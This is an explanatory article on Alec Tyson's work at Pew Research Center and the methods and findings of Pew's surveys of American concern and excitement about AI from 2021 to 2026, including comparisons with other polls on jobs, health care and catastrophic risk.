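# Alec Tyson and the Pew Research Center surveys of American attitudes to AI

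## Alec Tyson's work at Pew and how the surveys are made

Alec Tyson is a pollster who spent two decades at Pew Research Center, a research organisation in Washington, D.C., and co-wrote several of its reports on what Americans think of artificial intelligence (AI). Pew runs opinion polls and studies population trends, the news media, religion and technology. It is a subsidiary of the Pew Charitable Trusts, a charity that is also its main funder. Pew takes no policy positions and says so at the front of its reports, including Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026).

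The best-known figure from that work dates from August 2023, when Tyson and Emma Kikuchi reported in Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) that 52% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI, up from 38% the previous December. In an interview for TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It*, Tyson called this eight-month change "a notable shift in public opinion". The figure is easy to quote because it is a single number and a majority, and writers can compare it with newer results because Pew has repeated the question every year since. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for the website Our World in Data, Roser (2026) still put Pew's question at the top of a comparison of five surveys.

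### Tyson's publications on AI

Teams produce Pew's reports. Tyson's name has appeared in the byline of some, in the staff list of others, and only in the acknowledgments of still others.

*AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022), the first of the AI reports, came out in March 2022. It drew on a survey from November 2021, the first in which Pew asked about concern and excitement. Tyson was the last of the four named authors. The team consulted outside specialists while drafting the questions. Pew lists them in the acknowledgments, and they include the bioethicist Arthur Caplan and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute.

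More publications followed in early 2023. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reported the results of a six-question quiz on where people might encounter AI. Asked which of four email functions uses AI, 51% correctly chose spam filtering. Three in ten answered all six questions correctly. A week later, *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (Tyson, Pasquini and colleagues, 2023) reported on health care from the same survey. *How Americans view emerging uses of artificial intelligence* (Funk, Tyson and Kennedy, 2023) covered nine applications in fields from farming to the visual arts. The article with Kikuchi followed in August. An older version of Tyson's Pew staff page also lists an article on how often Americans think they interact with AI.

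Tyson had a smaller role in two later reports. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compared the public with specialists in April 2025. Pew named five primary researchers for it and listed Tyson in the wider research team. Tyson had left by the time Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* appeared in September 2025. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues wrote that report and thanked Tyson for guidance as a former associate director of research, which is also how Pew's staff page now lists Tyson. Ipsos (2025), a market research and polling company, had announced in July that Tyson was joining its US public affairs business as senior vice president and lead pollster. Ipsos (2026) gives Tyson as the contact for a Reuters/Ipsos poll of June 2026.

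Other researchers, some of them Tyson's former co-authors, have continued Pew's AI surveys. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) summarized five years of results in March. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) followed in June, and in August *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gave the latest figures on concern about AI. Monica Anderson and William Bishop wrote about party differences in September, and Yam and colleagues returned to health care in October.

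### From a home address to a published percentage

That latest reading comes from a survey that ran from June 22 to 28, 2026. The respondents all belong to the American Trends Panel, a standing group of US adults who regularly answer Pew's surveys. Pew recruits panel members from a random sample of home addresses and doesn't accept volunteers. It draws the addresses from a Postal Service file that covers between 90% and 98% of the population, and mails each household a letter with a small payment in advance. The adult in the household with the next birthday takes part, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). Without this rule, the person who answered would tend to be whoever opens the post or likes surveys. The result is a probability sample, in which nearly every adult has a known chance of selection. Before 2018, Pew recruited by dialling random telephone numbers.

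For the June survey, Pew picked 4,069 panelists. It took every non-Hispanic Asian adult on the panel, because a proportional sample would have included too few of them for precise estimates, and chose the others at rates meant to mirror the population. The research firm SSRS did the fieldwork. In 2022 Pew used Ipsos, Tyson's later employer, to manage the panel. SSRS tried the survey on a small group first, invited everyone else a day later, and sent reminders by email and text message. Panelists who answered by telephone could get up to six calls. Each respondent could claim $5 to $20, with larger sums for people who are harder to reach. The final sample was 3,488 people, 3,362 online and 126 by telephone, who answered in English or Spanish. Pew discarded two further interviews because the answers showed signs of carelessness.

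So 86% of the people whom Pew invited took part. That rate flatters the survey, since it starts counting only at the panel. Of the people whom Pew originally tried to recruit, 12% answered the recruitment survey. Of those whom it then invited to join, 74% agreed, and 40% of the joiners were still active by June 2026. Multiplied together:

0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.86 ≈ 0.03

So about three people answered for every hundred Pew tried to reach. This low response rate makes the results wrong only if those three think differently about AI from the other ninety-seven, and Pew relies mainly on weighting to guard against that.

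Weighting means counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches the adult population. Each panelist starts with a base weight, which is larger for people who were less likely to be recruited. Pew then adjusts the weights until the panel agrees with outside figures, and after the survey closes it adjusts them again for the people who answered. The figures on age, gender, education and race come from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and those on party, religion and frequency of internet use come from a separate reference survey. Pew also matches the sample to the turnout and result of the 2024 presidential election. Finally, it trims the most extreme weights, at the 1st and 99th percentiles, to keep a few people from swinging a result.

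In the December 2022 survey, only 930 of the 11,004 respondents, or about 8%, were under 30, while that age group makes up roughly a fifth of American adults. To correct for this, Pew had to count the average young respondent more than twice.

Weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody has measured. Pew weights by internet habits, which helps because people who are seldom online may well see AI differently. But suppose that, among people of the same age, education, party and internet habits, those who distrust technology are the ones who throw away letters from pollsters. Pew's figures would then understate concern, and nobody could tell from the weights.

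Finally, Pew publishes a topline, a document with the exact wording of each question and the percentages for every answer. Pew often holds some questions back for later release, so one week of interviews in June 2026 could supply both the August article by McClain and Park and the October report on health care.

### The wording of the concern question

The question at the centre of the series is short. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the topline of the June survey, it begins "Overall, would you say the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI)" and ends "in daily life makes you feel…". Respondents complete the sentence with one of these answers:

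- more excited than concerned
- more concerned than excited
- equally concerned and excited

Pew rotates the first two answers, so some people see "more excited" first and others see "more concerned" first. Some respondents tend to choose the first answer that seems acceptable, and rotation spreads the effect across both answers. The "equally" answer always comes last, so any effect of its position stays in the figures, though it should be much the same every year.

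The answers show how each person's concern about AI compares with their excitement. Someone who is terrified of AI and someone who is faintly uneasy both count as more concerned than excited if neither feels much excitement.

Pew has changed the wording of its concern question since November 2021, when it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". The question then opened with a definition, which said such programs "are designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", for instance recognising speech or pictures. By December 2022 Pew had dropped the words "computer programs". The topline in Kennedy and colleagues shows that it had also moved the definition to the question just before, on how much people had heard about AI, so respondents still read it moments earlier. In the June 2026 topline the concern question appears without a definition.

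From October 2016 to June 2024 the panel answered entirely online, and Pew provided tablets and data plans to members who had no internet at home. Since then Pew has also interviewed some members by telephone. People sometimes answer an interviewer differently than they would answer online, but this can hardly have had a large effect here. The 126 telephone interviews of June 2026 were under 4% of the total, so even a gap of 25 points between telephone and online answers would have moved the overall figure by about one point, before weighting. Since Pew reworded the question before December 2022 and added telephone interviews after June 2024, neither change can explain the jump that Tyson and Kikuchi reported.

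### What the margin of error covers

The margin of error is the range around a survey percentage within which the true figure would fall in about 95 of 100 such samples. In the simplest case, where every adult has the same chance of selection and every answer counts once, a percentage p from n people has a margin of

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is widest when p is one half, so pollsters usually use that value. With 3,488 respondents, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 3,488), or about 1.7 percentage points, while Pew Research Center reports 1.8.

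Most of the difference comes from weighting. When some people count for more than others, the result is less precise than the number of interviews suggests. A standard approximation gives the effective size of a sample as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If 50 people in a sample of 100 have a weight of 1 and the other 50 have a weight of 3, the weights add up to 200 and their squares to 500, so the effective size is 40,000 / 500 = 80. Weighting makes this sample more representative of the country but loses the precision of 20 interviews.

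The same reasoning in reverse implies that Pew's 3,488 interviews were about as precise as 3,000 unweighted ones. Weighting reduced the precision of the December 2022 survey much more. Its 11,004 interviews would have had a margin of 0.9 points in the simplest case, but Pew reported 1.4, which corresponds to an effective size of around 4,900. The 2022 survey was therefore only modestly more precise than the 2026 one, despite having three times as many interviews. This is probably because Pew invited every active panelist in 2022, whatever the mix, but in 2026 picked a group that already resembled the population and so needed less weighting.

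Margins of error are wider for smaller groups. In June 2026 the margin was 2.8 points for Republicans and 2.6 for Democrats, including independents who lean towards each party. For adults under 30 in December 2022 it was 4.3 points, so a change of a few points in that group needs more caution than the same change in the whole sample. The margin covers only sampling error. Pew warns that question wording and the practical difficulties of polling can add other errors, and the formula does not account for the 97% of people who never answered.

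### Why opt-in polls can mislead

Many polls are opt-in, meaning they survey people who have signed up to answer surveys, often for small rewards, rather than people recruited by letters to their addresses. The pollster can weight the respondents by age, education and party much as Pew does, but nobody knows what chance any adult had of being sampled, so the usual margin of error has no firm basis. Pew's response rate is 3%, so its respondents partly select themselves too, but Pew chose whom to ask and can count those who didn't respond.

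Careless or dishonest answers can also distort a survey, especially when the true figure is small. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked the question on its own panel and got 3%. If about 18 in every 100 people agreed with whatever the screen showed them, a true 3% would come out as 20%.

Random answers would distort the concern question less, though they would affect some results more than others. If the same 18 in 100 people picked one of its three answers at random, the 52% who were more concerned than excited in June 2026 would shrink to about 49%, a change few readers would notice. The 9% who were more excited than concerned would grow to about 13%, which would overstate the number of AI enthusiasts by nearly half.

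## Concern and excitement about AI, 2021 to 2026

Pew has put the concern question to its panel six times. McClain and Park list the results, as percentages of US adults:

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
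| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern rose in one step, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since. McClain and Park write that Americans "have become increasingly worried" about AI over the years. This is true compared with 2021, but concern has not increased since August 2023.

### Sampling error and changes of method

A change between two surveys has a wider margin of error than either survey alone, because sampling error affects both. For independent samples, the margin of the change is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Pew reported 1.4 points for both December 2022 and August 2023, which gives

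√(1.4² + 1.4²) ≈ 2.0

Apart from the 14-point rise, the changes in the series are much less certain. Retail Customer Experience's *Americans more concerned than excited about AI tech* (2022) reports that the first survey had 10,260 respondents, far too few to show that the one-point difference between 2021 and 2022 was a real change. The latest rise, from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026, was one-seventh the size of the 14-point rise, and sampling error alone could explain it. Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) drew on 5,023 respondents, so the margin of error for June 2025 was at least 1.4 points. Pew reported 1.8 points for June 2026, which makes the margin for the change at least 2.3 points.

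Mostly the same people answered the surveys before and after the step, which makes the step more convincing. According to the August 2023 methodology (Pew Research Center, 2023), Pew invited all 12,932 active panelists, of whom only 571 had joined that year. In December 2022 Pew had invited all 12,448 panelists then active, and 1,444 of them had not taken part. Even if all the newcomers and absentees were among the 11,201 people who answered in August, the other 9,186, or 82% of the August sample, must have answered both times. So the step can't have come from a different set of people, and many of the same people must have changed their answer.

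Repeated surveys can draw people's attention to a subject, and the December survey included many questions about AI. But the November 2021 survey did too, and concern barely changed over the next 13 months.

Pew changed the question's wording and the interview method at other times, but not during the eight months from December 2022 to August 2023, when concern rose. According to the topline from Pew Research Center (2023), Pew asked the same concern question in both months, immediately after the same question about how much people had heard about AI.

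### Where the 14 points came from

Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share of Americans who said they were equally concerned and excited about AI fell from 46% to 36%, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10%. The share who were more concerned than excited rose by 14 points, and the share who skipped the question rose by one. The drop in the "equally concerned and excited" group made up about two-thirds of the net shift.

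These figures show only the net change. Some people may have moved from "more excited" to "equally concerned and excited" while others moved from that group to "more concerned". Pew could settle this by following individual panelists from one survey to the next.

The size of the middle group affects how dramatic the shift was, because people whose concern and excitement were evenly balanced needed only a slight change in feeling to change their answer. The jump therefore doesn't mean that one American in seven went from calm to alarm within eight months. Even so, TechNewsWorld quoted Tyson calling the movement notable, and the rest of the series supports that description, since the figure has moved by no more than two points between any other consecutive surveys.

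### Awareness of AI

One possible explanation is that more people had heard about AI by August 2023, and that people who know more about it worry more. The survey of December 2022 gives some reason to doubt this. Kennedy and colleagues compared answers to the concern question with scores on their six-question quiz about everyday uses of AI:

| Quiz score | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
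| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six correct | 31 | 47 | 21 |
| Three to five correct | 39 | 46 | 14 |
| Two or fewer correct | 42 | 43 | 12 |

Concern about AI was lowest among people who did best on the quiz, but their knowledge may not be the reason. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% got every question right, compared with 14% of those with no more than a high school diploma. The gap between people with upper and lower incomes was similar. Education and income could have both raised people's scores and made them less concerned about AI.

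In their August 2023 article for Pew Research Center, Tyson and Kikuchi used a simpler measure, how much people said they had heard about AI. This is only a rough guide to knowledge, but it tracks the quiz results. In December 2022, 47% of those who had heard a lot got all six quiz questions right, compared with 4% of those who had heard nothing.

Between the two surveys, the share of adults who had heard a lot rose from 26% to 33%, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 15% to 10%. Tyson and Kikuchi found that concern had risen within the groups:

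- Among people who had heard a lot, it rose 16 points, from 31% to 47%.
- Among people who had heard a little, it rose 19 points, from 39% to 58%.

Sampling error in the August survey alone could produce the 3-point difference between these two rises, so it is safest to treat them as equal.

The published figures also allow a rough test of how much the growth in awareness contributed. Suppose that each group had kept its opinions of December 2022 and only the sizes of the groups had changed. The national total implies that about 46% of those who had heard nothing were more concerned than excited in December. With the group sizes of August 2023, national concern would have been

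0.33 × 31 + 0.56 × 39 + 0.10 × 46 ≈ 37

That is one percentage point below the actual December figure of 38%. Rounding makes the figure for people who had heard nothing imprecise, but the group is too small to change the result. The rise in concern did not come from people moving into a better-informed group whose members were already worried.

These answers don't show what people had heard about AI. Someone who had heard "a lot" in December 2022 could truthfully give the same answer in August 2023 after months of very different news. Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, told TechNewsWorld that negative headlines were to blame for the concern. He also thought the meaning of the term had shifted, and that people surveyed in 2021 "were thinking about very different technologies". If so, part of the rise in concern comes from a change in what people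 were judging, which could happen even though the question was worded identically in December 2022 and August 2023.

### ChatGPT as a possible cause

The obvious possible cause of the change is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. In a report on AI at work, Pew Research Center (2025) describes the chatbot's debut as the start of an era of rapid expansion. The timing fits only loosely. Pew began its December survey 12 days after the release and found almost exactly the same level of concern as a year earlier, so the change came over the following months.

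Most of the people who became more concerned can't have been reacting to their own experience of ChatGPT. Pew Research Center reported on the same day as Tyson and Kikuchi's article that most Americans had not used it. News coverage and conversation probably mattered more. Castro also pointed to the White House, which was meeting AI companies and warning about risks.

Concern rose by similar amounts across age groups and parties. Between December 2022 and August 2023, it grew by 13 points among adults under 30, by 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and by 16 in each of the two older groups. From 2021 to 2023, it grew by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. This suggests that the cause reached nearly everyone, which fits ChatGPT and the news about it, but also any other national story about AI from those months. Pew did not ask the question between December and August, so it is unclear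 whether concern jumped after a particular event or climbed steadily. Pew also had no comparison group of Americans who had missed the news about ChatGPT.

### Young adults kept moving

The national figure has been level since 2023, but some of the groups within it have not. McClain and Park give the percentage in each age group who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
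| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Adults under 30 were the least concerned group until 2025. Their excitement has fallen too, from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. They were once close to evenly divided, but the concerned now outnumber the excited by five to one.

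The 2026 figure for young adults comes from 569 interviews and has a margin of error of 4.7 points, according to the methodology for another report on the June survey by Pew Research Center (2026). The margin for this group in August 2023 was probably close to the 4.3 points of December 2022, since the two samples were almost the same size. The 13-point rise from 2023 to 2026 therefore has a margin of error of about 6.4 points. The 8-point rises in 2025 and 2026 are less certain individually, and the small dip in 2024 may well be noise.

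Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% to 55%. Over the same period, about a sixth of the group turned 30 and new adults took their place. If those who left held typical views, this turnover could have raised the share to only about 49%, even if every newcomer was more concerned than excited. Some people who were in the group throughout must therefore have changed their minds too.

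A question about health care shows the same pattern. Yam and colleagues found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to make patients' health worse rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026, while views nationally hardly changed. Among people aged 65 and over, the share who expect better health rose by 8 points. The 2026 answers to both questions come from the same June survey, so an unusually pessimistic sample of young people would have affected both. But concern among the young had already risen in a separate survey in 2025.

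National concern stayed level because people aged 50 to 64 moved the other way. Their concern fell 12 points, from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, far more than chance would suggest given the group's 2026 margin of error of 3.5 points. McClain and Park, whose article is about the young, say little about this drop. Under-30s make up about a fifth of American adults and people aged 50 to 64 about a quarter, so the two changes almost cancel out. In 2026 the 50-to-64 group was the least concerned of the four age groups, and its 8-point gap with the under-30s is larger than sampling error would readily explain.

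### The parties changed places

In the first survey, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022). Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) notes that a gap of similar size remained in 2023. By June 2025 the gap had closed, with concern at 50% among Republicans and 51% among Democrats.

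Anderson and Bishop report that Republican concern had fallen by 9 points since 2023, while concern among Democrats had risen from 46%. Over the next year, only Democratic concern changed much. Roser gives the 2026 figures as 56% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans. The two parties' margins of error, from the methodology that Pew Research Center (2026) published in July, combine to 3.8 points, so the 7-point gap between them is very unlikely to be due to chance.

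A plausible reason for the party shift is that AI has become associated with a Republican president. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of company reputations, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, against 35% of Democrats. The newspaper connected the shift with the new administration's support for AI and its looser regulation. That fits the fall in Republican concern between August 2023 and June 2025, a period that includes Donald Trump's return to office. But it doesn't explain why Democratic concern rose by 15 points from 2021 to 2023, under a Democratic president.

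YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, based on an opt-in poll of September 2026, found a wider gap between the parties than Pew did, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considering the risks of AI very serious. YouGov counts independents separately, and 45% of them agreed. Pew adds most independents to the party they lean towards, which pulls its two party figures closer together. The polls also asked different questions, and a person can be more concerned than excited about AI without considering its risks very serious. Judging by YouGov's headline, national concern may have started to climb again since Pew's June survey.

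### What a middle answer does to the figures

More than a third of the people who answered Pew's question in 2026 chose "equally concerned and excited". Roser compared the result with four other American polls from the same year, all using probability samples. They came from Gallup with Bentley University, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. In all five polls, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which answers people could choose from.

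Like Pew, Gallup offered a middle answer and found only 9% on the positive side. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. The negative share is almost the same as Pew's 52%, but the positive share is nearly four times Pew's.

Pew and Quinnipiac asked different questions, and a person can feel as much concern as excitement about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm. Quinnipiac's positive share is 25 points above Pew's and its negative share only 3 points above. If both polls had measured the same opinion, nearly everyone who left Pew's middle group to take a side would have had to favour AI. Quinnipiac also interviewed by telephone, three months before Pew's survey, and people may give a live interviewer a more positive answer. Still, Pew's 9% is closer to the share of Americans who are enthusiastic about AI with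 few reservations than to the share who think well of it.

Pew's ratio of more than five concerned people to each excited one needs the same caution, since it leaves out people who are equally concerned and excited. Quinnipiac asked a different question and found a ratio of about 1.6 to one. The finding that about half of Americans lean negative depends much less on which question is asked.

The Ipsos poll also measured strength of feeling, which Pew's question doesn't. It found that 17% of Americans thought AI was "extremely bad" for society and 2% thought it was "extremely good". Strong opinions about AI are therefore mostly negative, though most people don't hold one.

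### Other countries

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers concern and excitement about AI in 25 countries. According to IT-Online, a South African news site, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Americans were more worried than the median, with 50% more concerned and 10% more excited in June 2025.

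Pew Research Center found that about half of adults in Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, as in the United States, compared with only 16% in South Korea. No more than three in ten people in any country surveyed were more excited than concerned, even where concern was low.

A 37-country survey followed in 2026. In *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, Lippert (2026) reports that concern had grown in some places and was especially widespread in high-income countries. Wealth can be only part of the explanation, since in the 2025 survey rich South Korea was among the least worried countries and much poorer Brazil was among the most worried.

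## What Americans fear from AI and which uses they accept

The concern question records how people feel about AI but not why. In its first survey, in November 2021, Pew Research Center therefore also asked respondents to explain in their own words what worried or pleased them most. The 37% of adults who were more concerned than excited gave these reasons:

| Reason | % of the concerned group | Approximate % of all adults |
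| --- | --- | --- |
| Job loss | 19 | 7 |
| Privacy, surveillance or hacking | 16 | 6 |
| Loss of human connection and qualities | 12 | 4 |
| AI becoming too powerful | 8 | 3 |
| People misusing AI | 8 | 3 |
| People relying on AI too much | 7 | 3 |
| Failures and flaws in the technology | 6 | 2 |

The last column is the middle one multiplied by 0.37. For AI becoming too powerful, this gives 8% × 0.37, or about 3% of all adults. This is a minimum, because some of the 45% who were equally concerned and excited may have had the same fear.

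### Why one poll finds 3% and another 73%

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans surveyed in September 2026 were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Some of the gap between 3% and 73% probably reflects nearly five years of news, and Quinnipiac mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents. But much of it comes from how the pollsters asked. To count towards Pew's 3%, people had to think of the danger unprompted and care about it enough to write it down ahead of their other worries. Quinnipiac described the danger to everyone and asked how much it concerned them. Someone who mainly fears losing their job, but is a bit worried about the survival of humanity when a pollster brings it up, would be counted in the 73% but not the 3%.

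Job loss shows the same effect. About 7% of adults named it in 2021, but when Pew asked about it directly in 2024, 56% were extremely or very concerned.

An opt-in poll also suggests that the wording of the question matters more than when it is asked. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Concern has risen among liberals, but a direct question produced high figures in both groups from the start.

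Quinnipiac also asked people to choose the more concerning of two dangers, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. The 33% figure is a better estimate of how many people mainly fear AI itself than the 73% figure is.

### The risks people named in 2025

In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked American adults to rate the risks and benefits of AI for society separately. Of those surveyed, 57% rated the risks as high or very high, 25% rated the benefits that way, and 15% rated both as high.

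Pew then asked for reasons, and people could give more than one. Of those who saw high risks, 27% wrote that AI would weaken human skills and connections, for instance by making people lazy or less able to think critically. Another 18% mentioned its effect on accurate information, 17% doubted people's ability to control AI, and 11% feared crime and other malicious uses.

The 17% who wrote about control come to about 10% of all adults. The figure from 2021 was 3%, but the two questions were too different to show that the fear has tripled. The 2021 question asked about AI in daily life, and the later one asked about the risks to society. The category of control is also broad. It includes a man in his sixties who wrote that society "will be too slow to regulate and control AI", which is a complaint about lawmakers as much as a fear of machines.

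Pew has asked very little about extreme risk. Its September 2025 report is largely about the dangers of AI, but it contains no direct question on whether AI could cause a catastrophe or act against its makers' intentions. The subject came up only when respondents raised it themselves. Pew also found that 61% wanted more control over AI in their own lives, up from 55% in 2024. This doesn't necessarily reflect worry about AI escaping human control, since a person can want more say over the software at their bank or workplace without having thought about that risk.

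As a result, the longest-running series of surveys on American attitudes to AI does not show how opinion has changed on the danger that worries many AI safety researchers most. Anyone who wants to track that has to combine results from other pollsters, whose questions differ.

### Approval depends on the task

People who are wary of AI in general can still welcome particular uses. In the 2021 survey, Pew Research Center described six things that AI might do. 57% of adults were excited about AI that could do household chores, but only 9% about AI that could make important life decisions for them, and 9% about AI that could know their thoughts and behaviour. The other three fell in between:

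- For repetitive tasks at work, 46% were excited and 26% concerned.
- For diagnosing medical problems, 40% were excited and 35% concerned.
- For customer service calls, 27% were excited and 47% concerned.

Among people with no more than a high school diploma, 36% were concerned about AI taking over repetitive tasks, compared with 12% of those with a postgraduate degree. This is presumably because more people in the first group do such work for a living.

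The same survey included detailed questions about two technologies already in use. More people thought police use of facial recognition was a good idea for society than a bad one (46% to 27%), while more thought driverless cars were a bad idea than a good one (44% to 26%). More than a quarter were unsure in each case.

Widespread use of facial recognition by police won more support than driverless cars, but the benefits people expected don't explain why. Only 33% thought facial recognition would reduce crime, while 39% expected driverless cars to reduce deaths and injuries on the road. About two-thirds also thought facial recognition would let police track everyone's location at all times. Perhaps people mind a technology less when they expect police to use it on others than when they have to give up control of their own car, though this can't be confirmed from Pew's questions.

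Familiarity also doesn't explain which uses Americans accept. People who had heard a lot about driverless cars liked them more than people who had heard nothing about them, but people who had heard a lot about facial recognition liked it less than those who had heard nothing.

In August 2023, Tyson and Kikuchi found a similar split over what AI was already doing. Among adults, 49% thought it did more to help than hurt people looking for products and services online, but 53% thought it did more to hurt than help people keep their personal information private. Privacy was still a worry in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, in which 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expected it to make it more secure.

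Tyson's general rule is that there is "a good amount of support" for AI that helps a human make a judgement, and less for AI as "the final decision-maker" (Christensen, *Most Americans are uncomfortable with artificial intelligence in health care, survey finds*, CNN, February 2023). The 2021 survey fits this rule, as more people opposed than supported letting computer programs make the final decision on who gets a medical treatment, parole, a job interview or a mortgage.

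The June 2025 survey fits Tyson's rule less neatly. Pew asked how large a role AI should play in ten areas. Most people would give it at least a small role in forecasting the weather (74%), detecting financial crimes (70%), developing drugs (66%) and identifying suspects (61%). But 73% wanted AI to have no role in advising people about their faith in God, and 66% wanted it to have none in judging whether two people could fall in love. Advice about faith leaves the decision with the believer, so Tyson's rule would predict more tolerance than this. Many people seem to want AI kept out of some parts of life, even when a person makes the final decision.

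What people expect AI to do to human abilities points the same way:

| Ability | AI will make it worse (%) | AI will make it better (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking creatively | 53 | 16 |
| Forming meaningful relationships | 50 | 5 |
| Making difficult decisions | 40 | 19 |
| Solving problems | 38 | 29 |

People were least pessimistic about AI's effect on problem-solving, which is closest to the analytical work they are happy to give to AI. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic than those aged 65 and over about its effect on creativity (61% to 42%) and relationships (58% to 40%).

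Even so, 73% of Americans would let AI help with their day-to-day activities at least a little, though only 13% would let it help a lot.

### Health care in 2022 and 2026

Pew has studied health care more closely than any other use of AI, and opinion of this use appears to have soured. In December 2022, 60% of adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments, and 39% said they would be comfortable (Pew Research Center, 2023). In June 2026, 60% were uncomfortable and 30% were comfortable.

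However, Pew had changed the answer options. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) lists four answers for the earlier survey:

- very comfortable (7%)
- somewhat comfortable (32%)
- somewhat uncomfortable (37%)
- very uncomfortable (23%)

The 2022 survey didn't offer "not sure" as an answer, so anyone without a clear opinion had to pick a side or skip the question, and only 1% skipped it. In 2026, 10% answered "not sure" (Pasquini 2026, *Appendix*), which is about the size of the fall in comfort. Most of the people who were comfortable in 2022 were only "somewhat" comfortable, and some of them might well have chosen "not sure" if they could.

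Among people who took a side, comfort fell from 39% to 33%. But this comparison assumes that the unsure would have divided like everyone else, which nobody knows. The share who were uncomfortable was 60% in both years, and this is slightly stronger evidence of growing unease. A "not sure" option usually draws people from both sides, so discomfort might have been expected to fall. Unease may have increased slightly, but the two surveys can't establish that.

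The question of whether AI would lead to better or worse health for patients allows a more reliable comparison because it had the same three possible answers in both years. In 2022, 38% expected better health and 33% worse. In 2026, Yam and colleagues found 37% expecting better health and 36% worse.

As with AI in general, people's views of medical AI depended on the task. In 2022 Pew Research Center described four medical uses, each to about half of the sample, and asked people whether they would want them for their own care. AI for skin cancer screening was wanted by 65%, which means that many people who disliked the idea of a doctor relying on AI would still want it for this purpose. Fewer people would want the other three uses: 39% would want surgical robots that perform parts of an operation on their own, 31% would want AI that helps set their dose of pain medication, and 20% would want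 a mental health chatbot.

By 2026, Yam and colleagues could distinguish people's views of AI working alone from their views of AI whose work a human reviews. They found that 78% of adults were open to AI translating for patients, but two-thirds of those wanted a person to do the final check. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46% wanted it kept out of those decisions altogether.

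Tyson told Christensen that people who had heard a lot, a little or nothing about AI were "really in the same space": they all wanted health care to adopt it carefully. People more familiar with AI were, however, more supportive of particular technologies. In the same survey, 75% were more worried that providers would move too fast with AI than too slowly.

### Jobs

Job loss was the most common reason for concern in 2021, and more people now expect it. McClain and Park report that the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Only 5% expected more jobs in either year. The rise came mostly from people under 50:

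| Age | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 (%) | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 61 | 73 |
| 30–49 | 66 | 74 |
| 50–64 | 69 | 72 |
| 65 and over | 58 | 63 |

This may help explain why young adults have become more concerned about AI overall, since they have most of their working lives ahead of them. It does not explain why concern fell among people aged 50 to 64, since about as many of them expect job losses as before.

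### The public and AI experts

In 2024 Pew asked AI experts and the public many of the same questions. No register of AI experts exists to sample from, so Pew compiled a list of people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them in 2023 and 2024, and surveyed those who lived in the United States. Just over 1,000 answered. Nobody knows the makeup of the whole profession, so Pew could not weight the sample to match it, and the answers describe only the people who took part.

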